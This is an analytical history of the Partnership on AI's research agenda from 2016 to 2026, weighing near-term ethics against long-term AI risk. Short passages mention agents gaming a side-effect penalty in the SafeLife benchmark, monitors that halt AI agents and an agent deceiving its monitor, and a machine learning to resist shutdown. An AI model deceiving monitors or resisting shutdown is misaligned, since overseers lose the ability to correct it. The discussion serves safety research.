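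The independents who stayed were those with near-term concerns. Sears became the board's vice-chair, and Furman was still a member in 2021. Rose, who had threatened to leave if the organisation had no real power, was still on the board in 2023. Either she decided that the Partnership had enough power or she thought the seat was worth keeping anyway.

The 2021 page also shows that the board was no longer evenly split, as it had been in 2017. Seven members came from the founding companies and five from outside, and Finlay was the thirteenth. The split was even, at six each, only if Google and DeepMind still counted as one and Finlay counted with the nonprofits.

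## What the working groups and projects did, 2018 to 2026

For its first year and a half, the Partnership published principles, announcements and lists of topics, but no research. The working groups that the trustees had agreed on in Chicago began in spring 2018, and at first only three of the seven pillars had one.

| Group | Launch in 2018 | Co-chairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Labor, and the Economy | 25 April, New York | Elonnai Hickok, Centre for Internet and Society; Michael Chui, McKinsey | Limit the disruption AI causes to workers and labour markets |
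| Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI | 10 May, London | Edward Felten, Princeton; Verity Harding, DeepMind | Encourage AI that works well and respects all three principles |
| Safety-Critical AI | 24 May, San Francisco | Peter Eckersley, Electronic Frontier Foundation; Ashish Kapoor, Microsoft | Make AI safe, trustworthy and ethical in safety-critical settings |

Partnership on AI published a charter for each group on 1 August and put their combined membership at over 150. If the founders had wanted to give dangerous AI as little attention as possible, they could have started with social good, which had no group in 2018, and left safety for later. The group on collaboration between people and AI did not begin until 15 November, according to Partnership on AI's *Building a Community of Practice* (2018). A group on AI's social influences began the same day and planned to look first at the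 media, including synthetic media.

Victor Yuen of FaceMe, who went to the labour group's first meeting, described 15 to 20 people, among them Google's chief economist, and an organisation with "limited resources to deploy". The group chose three projects: a rating standard for companies' ethical practice, a set of case studies, and a framework to help developing communities prepare for AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also sent someone, so at least one partner with an interest in long-term risk was putting time into labour. The fairness group had 70 members. Heer, a member, reported that its London meeting produced four projects and that the group met again at Princeton in August.

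### The safety group's charter

Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and Kapoor was a principal researcher at Microsoft. Neither came from a partner that worked mainly on long-term risk, although the Future of Humanity Institute had chosen to work on this pillar. Eckersley had some interest in where AI was heading, since he had worked on a project at the foundation that measured progress in the field.

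In its charter, the group called AI safety "an urgent short-term question", because medicine, transport, engineering and computer security all needed systems that behave safely in uncertain and sometimes hostile surroundings. The group also called it "a pressing longer-term question", because people would need "social and technical foundations" for building safe, predictable and trustworthy AI as technologies became "more capable across various domains".

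The 2017 pillar had no equivalent of the second passage. It classified systems only by where people use them, whereas the charter also covers how capable they are. The charter changed the pillar's phrase about alignment with people's "ethics and preferences" to "ethics, needs, and normative expectations" and moved it to the longer-term question.

Partnership on AI credits each charter to its group's members and leaders, but it is not known who wrote the pillars. The charter is therefore better evidence than the pillars that people from outside the founding companies helped widen the agenda, though Kapoor and other company staff were also in the group.

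The change was modest. The group did not mention superintelligence or loss of control, and "longer-term" could have referred to cars in 2025. Its topics included attacks on deployed systems, computer security, human factors and ways to measure a system's safety and predictability. Better measurement might help with much more capable systems, but the group did not give that as a reason.

The sentence about capability was also dropped. *Our Work*, a later, undated list of Partnership on AI's six programmes, still describes safety as both a short-term and a longer-term question. But the longer-term question now concerns "environments that are uncertain, unanticipated, and potentially adversarial", a phrase the charter had used for the short-term one, and it no longer has any connection with more capable machines. Somebody probably shortened the charter's paragraph and merged its two halves.

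### Courts, workplaces and documentation

*Research, Publications & Initiatives*, a catalogue on the Partnership on AI's old website, summarises what the groups and staff produced. One of the most critical items is a report on risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice. These tools use data about past defendants to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. The Partnership found serious shortcomings in them and concluded that they were not ready for use in decisions to incarcerate people. It also listed ten requirements that jurisdictions should weigh before using them. In 2020 it opposed a particular tool, PATTERN, which it considered racially biased.

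The subject was close to that of the investigation Julia Angwin had led before the trustees invited her to Chicago. Taking this position probably did little harm to the founding companies, because the users were courts and prisons and the best-known tools came from specialist suppliers. It is some evidence that the Partnership took bias seriously, but weaker evidence that its members would accept similar criticism of their own products.

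The labour group's case studies covered three regions and three industries. The group began by interviewing managers about how AI had affected productivity and work. Managers know what a system cost and what it produced, but they are not the best source on how it changed their employees' jobs. The catalogue does not include the rating standard or the readiness framework that Yuen's meeting had also chosen.

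ABOUT ML, the main project on transparency, dealt with the documentation of machine-learning systems. Without it, a bank that buys a system may not know what data its developers trained it on or how they tested it. The project collected existing research and practice on what developers should write down, from design to deployment, and turned it into recommendations. The Partnership published a reference document in 2021 and ran pilots in 2022 with three organisations, including the software company Intuit and the UN's humanitarian office.

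A separate paper, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, examined how organisations used methods for explaining a system's decisions. The methods mostly helped the organisations' own engineers and did little for the people affected by the decisions. This was an awkward result for the Partnership, whose founders had promised AI that people could understand. It is less discouraging for long-term safety, since engineers would be the ones who had to notice a system pursuing something they never intended.

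### SafeLife

The safety group had listed benchmarks and test environments among its possible products. Eckersley, who became the Partnership's director of research in September 2018, built one with his colleague Carroll Wainwright. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley 2019) addressed the first of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, side effects, in which a machine damages things nobody told it to protect.

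SafeLife is a game for software agents that learn by trial and error. The agent moves around a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three of its neighbours are, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent can add or remove cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it creates on a blue goal square and one for each red cell it removes, and it loses those points if those changes are undone. It also earns one point for reaching the exit.

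Many boards also contain SafeLife's version of the vase, fragile green patterns that are worth nothing to the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley thought it would be cheating to penalize an agent specifically for touching green cells during training, because it could learn to spare them without learning to be careful in general.

To measure the damage, they run each board twice, once with the agent and once without it, up to the time the agent finished. They then let both boards continue for 1,000 steps and record how often each square contains a living green cell. They compare these averages because some boards change at random and so have no single undisturbed state.

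The score is the least work needed to turn one set of averages into the other, a measure called the earth mover's distance. Moving one cell *d* squares counts as tanh(*d*/5) units of work, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the distance grows. A green cell that ends up permanently one square from where it would have been adds tanh(0.2), or about 0.20. A cell five squares away adds about 0.76, and a cell the agent destroys adds 1. Wainwright and Eckersley then divide the total by the most damage possible on that board, and a perfectly careful agent scores 0.

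Amodei and colleagues had also preferred comparison with a world in which the machine did nothing. That requires a full simulation of the board, so it suits testing better than training. During training, each step can be compared with doing nothing, but a car trained that way might learn that letting go of the steering wheel is the least disruptive action.

For training, Wainwright and Eckersley therefore used a cruder rule. The agent received a fixed penalty for every square that differed from its state at the start of the level, except for the agent's goals and the square it stood on. They tested the trained agents on 100 levels of each kind, ten times per level.

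| Task | Penalty per changed square | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns on a still board | 0 | 48% | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 42% | 0.21 |
| | 2 | 27% | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns on a still board | 0 | 76% | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 70% | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 53% | 0.10 |
| Remove patterns on a board with random growth | 0 | 76% | 0.28 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 |

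Agents without a penalty did a lot of damage. They became somewhat safer early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their goals, but not as their skill improved further. On still boards, a penalty of 1 reduced the damage by 30 to 40% and lowered performance by six percentage points. Larger penalties reduced damage mainly by making the agents do less.

On boards where yellow cells grew at random, the penalty gave the agent a reason to destroy the new growth, because such a board moves away from its starting state whatever the agent does. Amodei and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure in 2016. With a penalty of 0.5, damage to the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91, where leaving them alone scores about 0.1. With a penalty of 1.5, the agent hardly damaged anything but completed only 1% of its task.

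In a further test, agents only had to walk to the exit, past green patterns that break and yellow ones that grow back. Without a penalty, they reached it in 64% of runs. A penalty of 0.1 lowered this to 6.7% and did not reduce the damage to the green patterns.

Wainwright and Eckersley presented SafeLife as a benchmark for other people's methods, and some researchers soon used it that way. *SafeLife 1.0* had mentioned attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue some other goal, but cautioned that the method needed more research before it would work in large, changing environments. Six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested the method on SafeLife, using a single extra goal. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used the game's damage signal to train a separate safety agent, which was meant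 to carry over to new tasks.

This may or may not count as long-term safety. Wainwright and Eckersley justified it by saying that real-world deployment was approaching, and did not mention superintelligence. But the problem came partly from researchers who had more capable systems in mind, and such researchers also helped with the game. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, tried it before its release, as did Rohin Shah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had both worked in Stuart Russell's circle at Berkeley. It is uncertain whether lessons from a 26-by-26 grid would apply to a machine that can outwit its designers, and the same was true of the cleaning robot.

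### Publication norms and the record of failures

The work on publication norms concerned when researchers should hold back or delay results that other people could misuse. OpenAI had made the question topical in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, its text-generating model. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI discussed the question on a panel at the partners' meeting in London that September, which is described in Partnership on AI's *Co-Creating the Future of Responsible AI*.

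Sandberg and Critch are the only speakers from long-term risk organisations in the Partnership's account of that meeting. The other sessions were about criminal justice, workers, facial recognition, the media and documentation, and the opening conversation was about civil rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which employed long-term safety researchers, came to announce a research fellowship on diversity and inclusion.

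The project's white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), made six recommendations for anticipating harm before publication. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* endorsed them in an editorial. Partnership on AI also reports that Meta drew on the paper and cited it when releasing OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022. The citation shows that the advice reached a founding company, but not what Meta would have done without it.

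The Partnership also supported the launch of the AI Incident Database in 2020. The database collects reports of AI failures, more than 1,000 so far, to help developers avoid repeating them. Because it covers only failures that have already happened, it could reflect the risk of a permanent loss of control only through smaller incidents that look like early signs.

### Counting the output

The Partnership's catalogue is undated, but it probably comes from 2020, since it describes the publication-norms project as still under way. It has 16 entries and omits the Incident Database, which brings the total to 17. The table below classifies each project as near-term or long-term according to the problem it addresses, and as both if it deals with present systems but addresses a problem that long-term safety researchers were also working on.

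| Subject | Near-term | Both | Long-term only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, transparency and accountability | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work and the economy | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collaboration between people and AI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Media | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 (Incident Database) | 2 (SafeLife, publication norms) | 0 | 0 |
| Visas for AI researchers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

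Some of these judgments are debatable. A stricter reader might count publication norms as near-term, because the catalogue's summary mentions only misuse, accidents and unintended consequences. A more generous reader might move the paper on explanations into the second column. Either way, no project was only about long-term risk. The count also gives a single paper the same weight as a project lasting several years.

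The count doesn't explain why the effort went where it did. In *Our Approach*, a later page, Partnership on AI says it picks subjects where it has the right skills and experts, where its public voice is needed and which fit its existing work. It also wants partners to show commitment, for example with money. With three long-term risk groups among its first 53 partners, it would have found it hard to meet those conditions for a project on superintelligence, even if nobody objected to one. The requirement to fit existing work is a further obstacle, because near-term projects make more near-term projects likely. The same 14 out of 17 could have come from companies that wanted to avoid the subject or from staff who sincerely thought it less urgent.

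### Foundation models

The Partnership came closest to addressing long-term risk in 2023, when developers were releasing ever larger general-purpose models. That October, about a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it asked for public comments on *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on large amounts of data, and developers can adapt them to many purposes.

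The guidance has 22 guidelines. How many apply depends on how capable a model is and how widely the developer releases it. All 22 apply to the most capable group, "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models, if the developer offers them under restricted access. The Partnership advised developers to release such models in stages, limiting access until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

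The Partnership on AI's website for the guidance, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, defines this group. A model belongs to it if it meets any one of several tests, such as being significantly more capable than existing models, using far more computing power, or acting directly in the real world. Another test is evidence of "self-learning capabilities exceeding current AI". This is fairly close to the Asilomar principle on systems that improve themselves, and closer than anything in the tenets or the pillars. The safety pillar had sorted systems by workplace, whereas the new guidance sorted them mainly by capability.

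The Partnership also mapped 16 kinds of risk, arranged from known to speculative. They include bias, disinformation, environmental damage and the treatment of workers who label data. Two could be catastrophic: help with malicious activities such as making bioweapons, and the automation of crimes such as cyberattacks. Both involve a person misusing the model. The map does not include the risk of a model escaping human control.

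The omission is more informative here than it was in 2017. The Partnership defined speculative risks as those that are uncertain, hypothetical, or not yet repeatedly observed or thoroughly studied, and loss of control fits that definition well. The Partnership noted under the map that it doesn't cover everything, and in the first guideline it asked developers to look for "novel or emerging risks", so a developer worried about loss of control could include it. But the Partnership had to choose its examples, and the subject was not obscure by October 2023, since Horvitz had signed the statement on extinction five months earlier.

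One guideline does touch on switching systems off, recommending that developers have a policy for retiring a model. The Partnership pointed out that once a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have been published, the developer can't withdraw the systems other people build with them. The obstacle to shutdown here is that other people have copies, whereas Orseau and Armstrong had worried about a machine that learns to resist being switched off.

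A year later, in 2024, Partnership on AI revised its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It added advice for companies that adapt or host models or build applications with them, in response to public comments about who in the supply chain should be responsible for what. The new advice focused particularly on open models.

### Agents, and the agenda in 2026

By 2025 the safety team had turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel instead of only producing text. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, written by staff and outside co-authors, including some from OpenAI and Microsoft, called for automated monitors that watch an agent as it works and stop it or alert a person when something looks wrong. It argued that monitoring matters most when the stakes are high, when the agent has a lot of freedom, and when its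 actions are hard to undo, as with payments and deleted records.

A monitor that can halt an agent is useful against both ordinary mistakes and a system that is slipping out of control. The Partnership's summary of the report covers ordinary mistakes, describing failures "to meet user goals" that might cost money, endanger someone or break a critical process. It doesn't discuss an agent that tries to deceive its monitor. By the rule used for the earlier projects, the report counts as both near-term ethics and long-term safety. The team's work on monitoring had a seed grant from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* announced that a new AI Safety Steering Committee would continue it.

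Safety was still a small part of the partnership's work in 2025. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* groups the year's work under agents, human flourishing, inclusivity and trust, and global policy. The full version lists 14 publications and activities. Three are reports on agents, one from the safety team and two on law and governance. The other 11 include work on synthetic media, demographic data, workers and companies' disclosures about AI. The partners now included the Korea AI Safety Institute, and the Future of Life Institute and Russell's centre were still members. Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei went on to co-found, was not listed as a partner.

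Partnership on AI's 2026 website lists its safety programme, formerly "Safety-Critical AI", as "AI Safety", one of seven areas alongside human connection, labour, enterprise AI, public policy, philanthropy and a European committee. The new name no longer ties the programme to places such as hospitals and roads. The programme's head, Madhulika Srikumar, also sits on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to her author's note in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. This gives the Partnership a closer personal link to the study of existential risk than either of the safety group's first co-chairs provided through their employers.

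Partnership on AI lists safety on its agenda and catastrophic misuse on its 2023 map of risks. It does not name long-term risk, in the sense of losing control of AI, in its list of research areas, the map or the annual report's headings. The plan for 2027 to 2031 seems unlikely to change this. Partnership on AI says the plan's central theme is trust across the chain of organisations that build, supply and use AI, and it intends to concentrate on human connection, well-being and shared prosperity.

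## How journalists, critics and members read the emphasis

Journalists were contrasting the Partnership's agenda with existential risk before the Partnership had a name. In the *New York Times* on 1 September 2016, John Markoff began with the fears that science-fiction films had spread, then told readers that for the next decade or two they should worry more about robots taking their jobs or bumping into them on the highway. He wrote that science fiction had focused on AI's "existential threat", while researchers from the five companies were discussing "more tangible issues".

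Markoff did not attribute this contrast to anyone. He cited four unnamed people involved in creating the group, but only on its basic intention of making AI research benefit people. Insiders presumably also told him what the talks covered. The comparison with science fiction looks like his own, since he had written *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* the year before. Peter Stone was the only person in the story who openly dismissed superintelligence, but he was talking about Stanford's report and had no part in founding the Partnership.

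### What reporters inferred and what founders told them

On launch day, several reporters thought the companies wanted to calm the public. Statt's headline in The Verge described them as teaming up to "pacify fears", and The Register, a British technology site, used almost the same phrase. Quartz's reporter thought a large part of the mission was to "assuage fears". The Next Web's *Google, Facebook and Microsoft team up to clear the air about AI* (2016) opened with Elon Musk's claim that AI was the biggest threat to human existence.

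Public radio stations carried a more practical account from NPR. In the copy on WGBH's site, the reporter mentions computer overlords only as a subject of jokes, then discusses voice assistants and spam filters. The table separates five reporters' own statements from those they attributed to people involved in the Partnership.

| Report | The reporter's own words about fear | What the reporter attributed to insiders |
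|---|---|---|
| Markoff, *New York Times* | The existential threat belongs to science fiction | AI research should benefit people |
| Statt, The Verge | The companies want to "pacify fears" | Horvitz mentioned an "echo chamber of anxiety" and hidden bias |
| Quartz | The group wants to "head off" fears about jobs, unequal wealth and a superintelligence bent on world domination | Horvitz said they had discussed sharing training data to help others avoid bias |
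| Parloff, Fortune | Fear of job loss is rational, and fear of robots ruling the earth is irrational or premature | Ralf Herbrich of Amazon wanted to "improve customer trust" |
| NPR, on WGBH | The group hopes to reduce fears and misperceptions | Guruduth Banavar of IBM said its goals were near-term |

Only the reporters mention superintelligence by name. The claim that the companies wanted people to stop worrying about it therefore rests on the reporters' inferences and Horvitz's four words about anxiety. Those inferences may be correct, since Statt and Quartz's reporter both heard the founders on a press call and could have picked up more than they quoted. But the reporters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they worked from the same call and press release, and some of them probably read each other's stories.

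Herbrich, who represented Amazon, came closest to admitting a commercial motive. He hoped that including the best people in the field would improve customer trust and benefit society. He did not indicate whether he meant distrust of near-term errors, such as a misjudged loan application, or fear that AI might eventually take over the world.

Banavar's remark is ambiguous. NPR's reporter paraphrased him as hoping that the group would last for the long haul while its goals were near-term, and then listed an education forum, a plan and an opening event. He appears to be saying openly that the Partnership would not address long-term issues, but he may have meant only that the listed items were its first tasks. The remark sounds more like a decision about which issues to cover because the reporter placed it directly after Kambhampati's hope that the group would avoid doomsday scenarios.

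Parloff, in dividing fears into rational and irrational ones, went further than Horvitz, who had wanted researchers to keep investigating loss of control. Parloff also hedged about the motive, writing that the Partnership "appears to be aimed" at public concerns, so later writers who cite Fortune for the companies' intentions are citing his impression.

Quartz's list of three fears is easier to test. Eight months later, the Partnership devoted a pillar to jobs and the sharing of AI's gains, but none to superintelligence. If the companies wanted to "head off" all three fears, they did so by studying two and leaving out superintelligence. The diversion account predicts this, but sincere founders who thought superintelligence far-fetched would have done the same.

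The Christian Science Monitor, by contrast, linked the Partnership to existential risk. *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition* mentioned Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute and claimed that industry leaders had been tackling "existential risks" for years. Its examples were the Partnership and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, whose first report had set the singularity aside only four weeks earlier. If a company had hoped to draw public attention away from extinction, it would have only partly succeeded with the press.

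### Why long-term advocates welcomed it

The Future of Life Institute also presented the launch as news about safety. Conn wrote in her headline that the biggest companies in AI had partnered "to Keep AI Safe", but her article mostly quoted the press release and the founders, none of whom promised this in the quoted passages. A week later the editors of *EA Newsletter* (2016), a monthly bulletin for the effective altruism movement, called the launch "big news in the area of AI safety". They also described a partnership "to keep AI safe", so they probably took the idea from Conn's headline.

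Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, "strongly" welcomed the Partnership in a statement the day after the launch. He first discussed fairness, bias, opaque algorithms and jobs. He then said AI would be so transformative in the longer term that it was prudent to think about its safe development and the risks of more advanced systems. He thought the companies' research leaders were among the people best placed to do this because they could see where the field would be in ten years.

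His welcome shows that a long-term advocate hoped the Partnership would work on both near-term ethics and long-term safety. It isn't evidence that the companies had promised this, and he didn't claim they had. He looked forward to collaborating on "many of" the research issues the Partnership highlighted.

The Partnership on AI published Bostrom's comment, with the word "encouraging", among the endorsements on its website, near one from Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. Eight days before the launch, Etzioni had published an article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". Bostrom was the best-known defender of the view that superintelligent AI is a threat. The Partnership printed only favorable comments, but both men were willing to supply one. Both could welcome the Partnership because neither had to say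 what it should do about superintelligence.

The people concerned with long-term risk who commented that week did not treat the Partnership as an opponent. Politeness and the prospect of access explain some of this. Bostrom's institute joined within eight months and the Future of Life Institute within thirteen.

There was also a strategic reason to support a near-term agenda. Eight days after the launch, Baum (2016), who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that researchers could tackle near-term and long-term threats together, though he did not mention the Partnership. He gave the example of preventing harmful side effects. Engineers want to stop a drone built to kill terrorists from also killing civilians, and they would want to stop a superintelligent stock trader from physically attacking people.

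Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, thought that emphasising near-term AI would often be worthwhile, because researchers and officials were more interested in it. Work on present harms could teach AI researchers to care about their effects on society. Some of them might then think about future generations too, and the habit might last until AI that is now far off became an ordinary product. Governments that learned to make policy for self-driving cars would also have more expertise when they had to deal with more dangerous AI.

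The case for starting with near-term work depends on whether the habit it builds lasts and spreads. The Partnership's record offers a little support. It began with AI in hospitals and on roads, and by 2023 it was advising developers on frontier models and warning that the models could help people make biological weapons. It still had not named loss of control as a risk. By then, however, the models had changed what people worried about, so the Partnership might have taken up the subject even without six years of near-term work.

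Baum's paper also offers evidence about Dario Amodei's aims as a trustee, which are otherwise hard to establish. Amodei gave an interview about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in August 2016. According to Baum, who took part, Amodei considered the problems relevant to both near-term and long-term AI, which made the distinction unnecessary. Amodei also said that people on both sides had praised *Concrete Problems*. A trustee with that view might have seen no need for a pillar on superintelligence, as long as the safety pillar left room for the right technical work. His silence about the pillars is therefore poor evidence that anyone overruled him.

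### Secret meetings

Early hostility came from people worried about present harms. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* about the damage done by opaque algorithms, was furious when she read Markoff's story. In *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings*, a post on her blog mathbabe, she picked out the sentence in which four anonymous insiders promised that AI research would benefit people. She objected that the public had no way of knowing how those insiders thought about benefit and harm, who they expected might suffer, or how they would measure it. She wanted an open, public discussion.

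One of her readers compared the story to a whitewash meant to reassure everyone that the situation was under control. So people with no particular interest in superintelligence suspected the companies of managing public opinion before the Partnership had a name.

The companies answered part of O'Neil's complaint by naming their representatives and publishing the tenets at launch, giving outsiders half the board's votes four months later, and telling Statt they would publish details of their meetings. But the Partnership never said who wrote its pillars. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), it still rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Her objection applies equally to both sides of the debate, because readers would need the same missing records to learn why the agenda omits extinction or how the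 companies decided what counts as bias.

### "Ethical AI" and the fear of bans

Rodrigo Ochigame argued the charge of ethics washing in detail in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to the Partnership.

Ochigame wrote that a government could leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or even ban it. Companies tend to accept the first two and oppose bans. Talk of bias and fairness suits them because it implies that engineers can fix the technology and companies can then keep selling it. In 2019 three California cities and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Ochigame added that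 large firms might even prefer a mild law to none, since they can afford compliance teams more easily than small rivals can.

If Ochigame is right, a company afraid of regulation does better to discuss its products in terms of bias than to talk about the distant future, because the argument is then about how to fix the products. This answers the objection that such a company would rather talk about the distant future. But on this account, the subject companies wanted to avoid was a ban on facial recognition, so they could have emphasized bias without thinking about extinction at all.

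The main evidence about the Partnership concerns Senate Bill 10, a Californian law that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of algorithms to assess whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help with a statement to the state's Judicial Council, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". This seems to conflict with the founders' promise not to lobby, although, as Ochigame concedes, it may not meet the legal definition of lobbying.

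Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use the tools. They thought the draft treated a question of justice as a technical problem that better data could solve. One colleague complained that nonprofits did not have "any power" in the Partnership and only lent it legitimacy with their names. The staff then added to the draft that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession".

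The Partnership's output looks better than this account suggests. The statement Ochigame describes was probably an early form of the Partnership's critical report on risk assessment, since both set out requirements for using the tools. VentureBeat later described the Partnership as having opposed the use of these tools before trial. Ochigame's criticism is still partly right, because listing requirements suggests that a tool that met them would be acceptable.

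The claim about power is too strong when applied to the board, where nonprofit trustees had half the votes. It may be fair for individual projects, where a nonprofit that disliked a draft had to persuade the staff.

Ochigame also reported on a private meeting in January 2019 at which Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both claimed their original intentions had been nobler. Before the meeting, Ito had written to Ochigame's group that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be "much more substantive".

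If the account is accurate, Suleyman, one of the Partnership's two founding co-chairs, thought within three years that the wider effort had gone wrong. The account also suggests that he had not intended this. But it relies on Ochigame's description of the meeting and a message quoted from Ito, and a founder would tend to recall good intentions. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Ochigame was not a neutral observer, having urged Ito to leave the Partnership the month before. Ito stayed, although he had complained in another private message that the Partnership would "water down" what his group tried to say.

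Ochigame lists AI Now among the institutions that received company money. Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded it. This funding makes AI Now a less independent check on the Partnership's choice of subjects, but it doesn't show that AI Now's founders wrote about discrimination to please the companies.

### Access Now's year as a partner

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership in 2019 and left a year later. It announced in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it would press for enforceable accountability. It considered ethical principles only a first step towards binding safeguards. The Partnership had no power to bind anyone, so the two were likely to disagree from the start.

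In its resignation letter of October 2020, Access Now complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted red lines, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and did not believe the Partnership would ever support such a ban. It did not complain in the letter that the Partnership ignored superintelligence or spent too much time on it.

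Terah Lyons, the executive director, told VentureBeat that consensus among such different members took time and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. She thought companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their membership, and cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge and the Partnership's work on fairness. She declined to name the companies that had taken part in the fairness work, so outsiders could not check whether it had changed them. Joining a technical competition is also a smaller change than giving up a product.

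On facial recognition, the Partnership published an educational resource but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Lyons explained that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect. A simpler reason may be that its members disagreed. Amazon and Microsoft were well-known suppliers of facial recognition, while three other partners, the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported bans.

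This is the best evidence outside the founding texts that the Partnership avoided subjects its members could not agree on. Police forces were already using facial recognition, so it was not a distant or speculative concern. Members also disagreed about the risk scores used in courts, but the Partnership criticised those firmly, and Ochigame had noted that none of the major member firms sold them for pretrial decisions. The companies' commercial interests therefore seem to have mattered more than disagreement alone, though two cases are too few to prove it, and Lyons's explanation could account for both.

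Other near-term subjects also received little attention. Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. A congressional subcommittee had just concluded that four of the Partnership's founding companies were monopolies. The Partnership had a new initiative on sharing prosperity, which was a less confrontational approach to the same problem.

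Critics on the left therefore did not believe that near-term ethics had won, even though six of the seven pillars and most of the output were plainly about present uses of AI or its effects on society. Ochigame and Access Now wanted bans and enforceable rules, and the Partnership offered neither. They would have been just as dissatisfied if it had never mentioned alignment. Because the Partnership's advice was voluntary on both near-term ethics and long-term safety, companies had very little to lose if it favoured near-term ethics.

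Access Now was also one of more than a hundred members, over half of them nonprofits. The three groups that backed bans were all still partners when Access Now left. They may have thought the Partnership was useful, or found that membership was not much of a burden.

### Whether the division makes sense

Some scholars thought it was a mistake to oppose near-term and long-term concerns. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had welcomed the Partnership in 2016, observed that two seemingly separate communities of researchers studied the two sets of issues. They argued that the issues had many connections and that it was wrong to see them as disconnected.

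Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, asked what people meant by the two terms. Carina Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute and Jess Whittlestone at Cave's, so both belonged to partner organisations. They found that writers ran together four separate matters:

- Capabilities: whether the concern is about current AI or much more advanced systems
- Impacts: whether the effects are immediate or far in the future
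- Certainty: whether people understand the issue well or can only speculate
- Extremity: whether the focus is on harms of every size or mainly on the largest

Whether an issue is near-term or long-term is a matter of degree. A present system can have long-term effects, for example if biased algorithms entrench inequality so deeply that later reforms cannot undo it. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that the division into two camps led researchers to neglect such cases.

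Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. As Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied, Bostrom had never claimed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and practical it was to work on the risk now. Confusing that question with when superintelligence will arrive can also affect judgments about the Partnership. If superintelligence is decades away, that is a reason to leave it off an agenda only if nothing useful can be done about it in the meantime.

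The table applies their four questions to subjects the Partnership could have taken up. The placements are rough, and readers may dispute some of them.

| Subject | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | In the Partnership's work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in courts | Existing tools | Immediate, with effects that can last for years | Well documented | Large numbers of defendants | Yes, a critical report |
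| Job losses | Existing systems and their successors | Years or decades | Uncertain | Whole economies | Yes, a pillar from 2017 |
| Help with making bioweapons | The most capable current models | Could be sudden and lasting | Uncertain | Catastrophic | Yes, on the 2023 map of risks |
| Loss of human control | Much more capable systems | Permanent | Speculative | All of humanity | Not by name |

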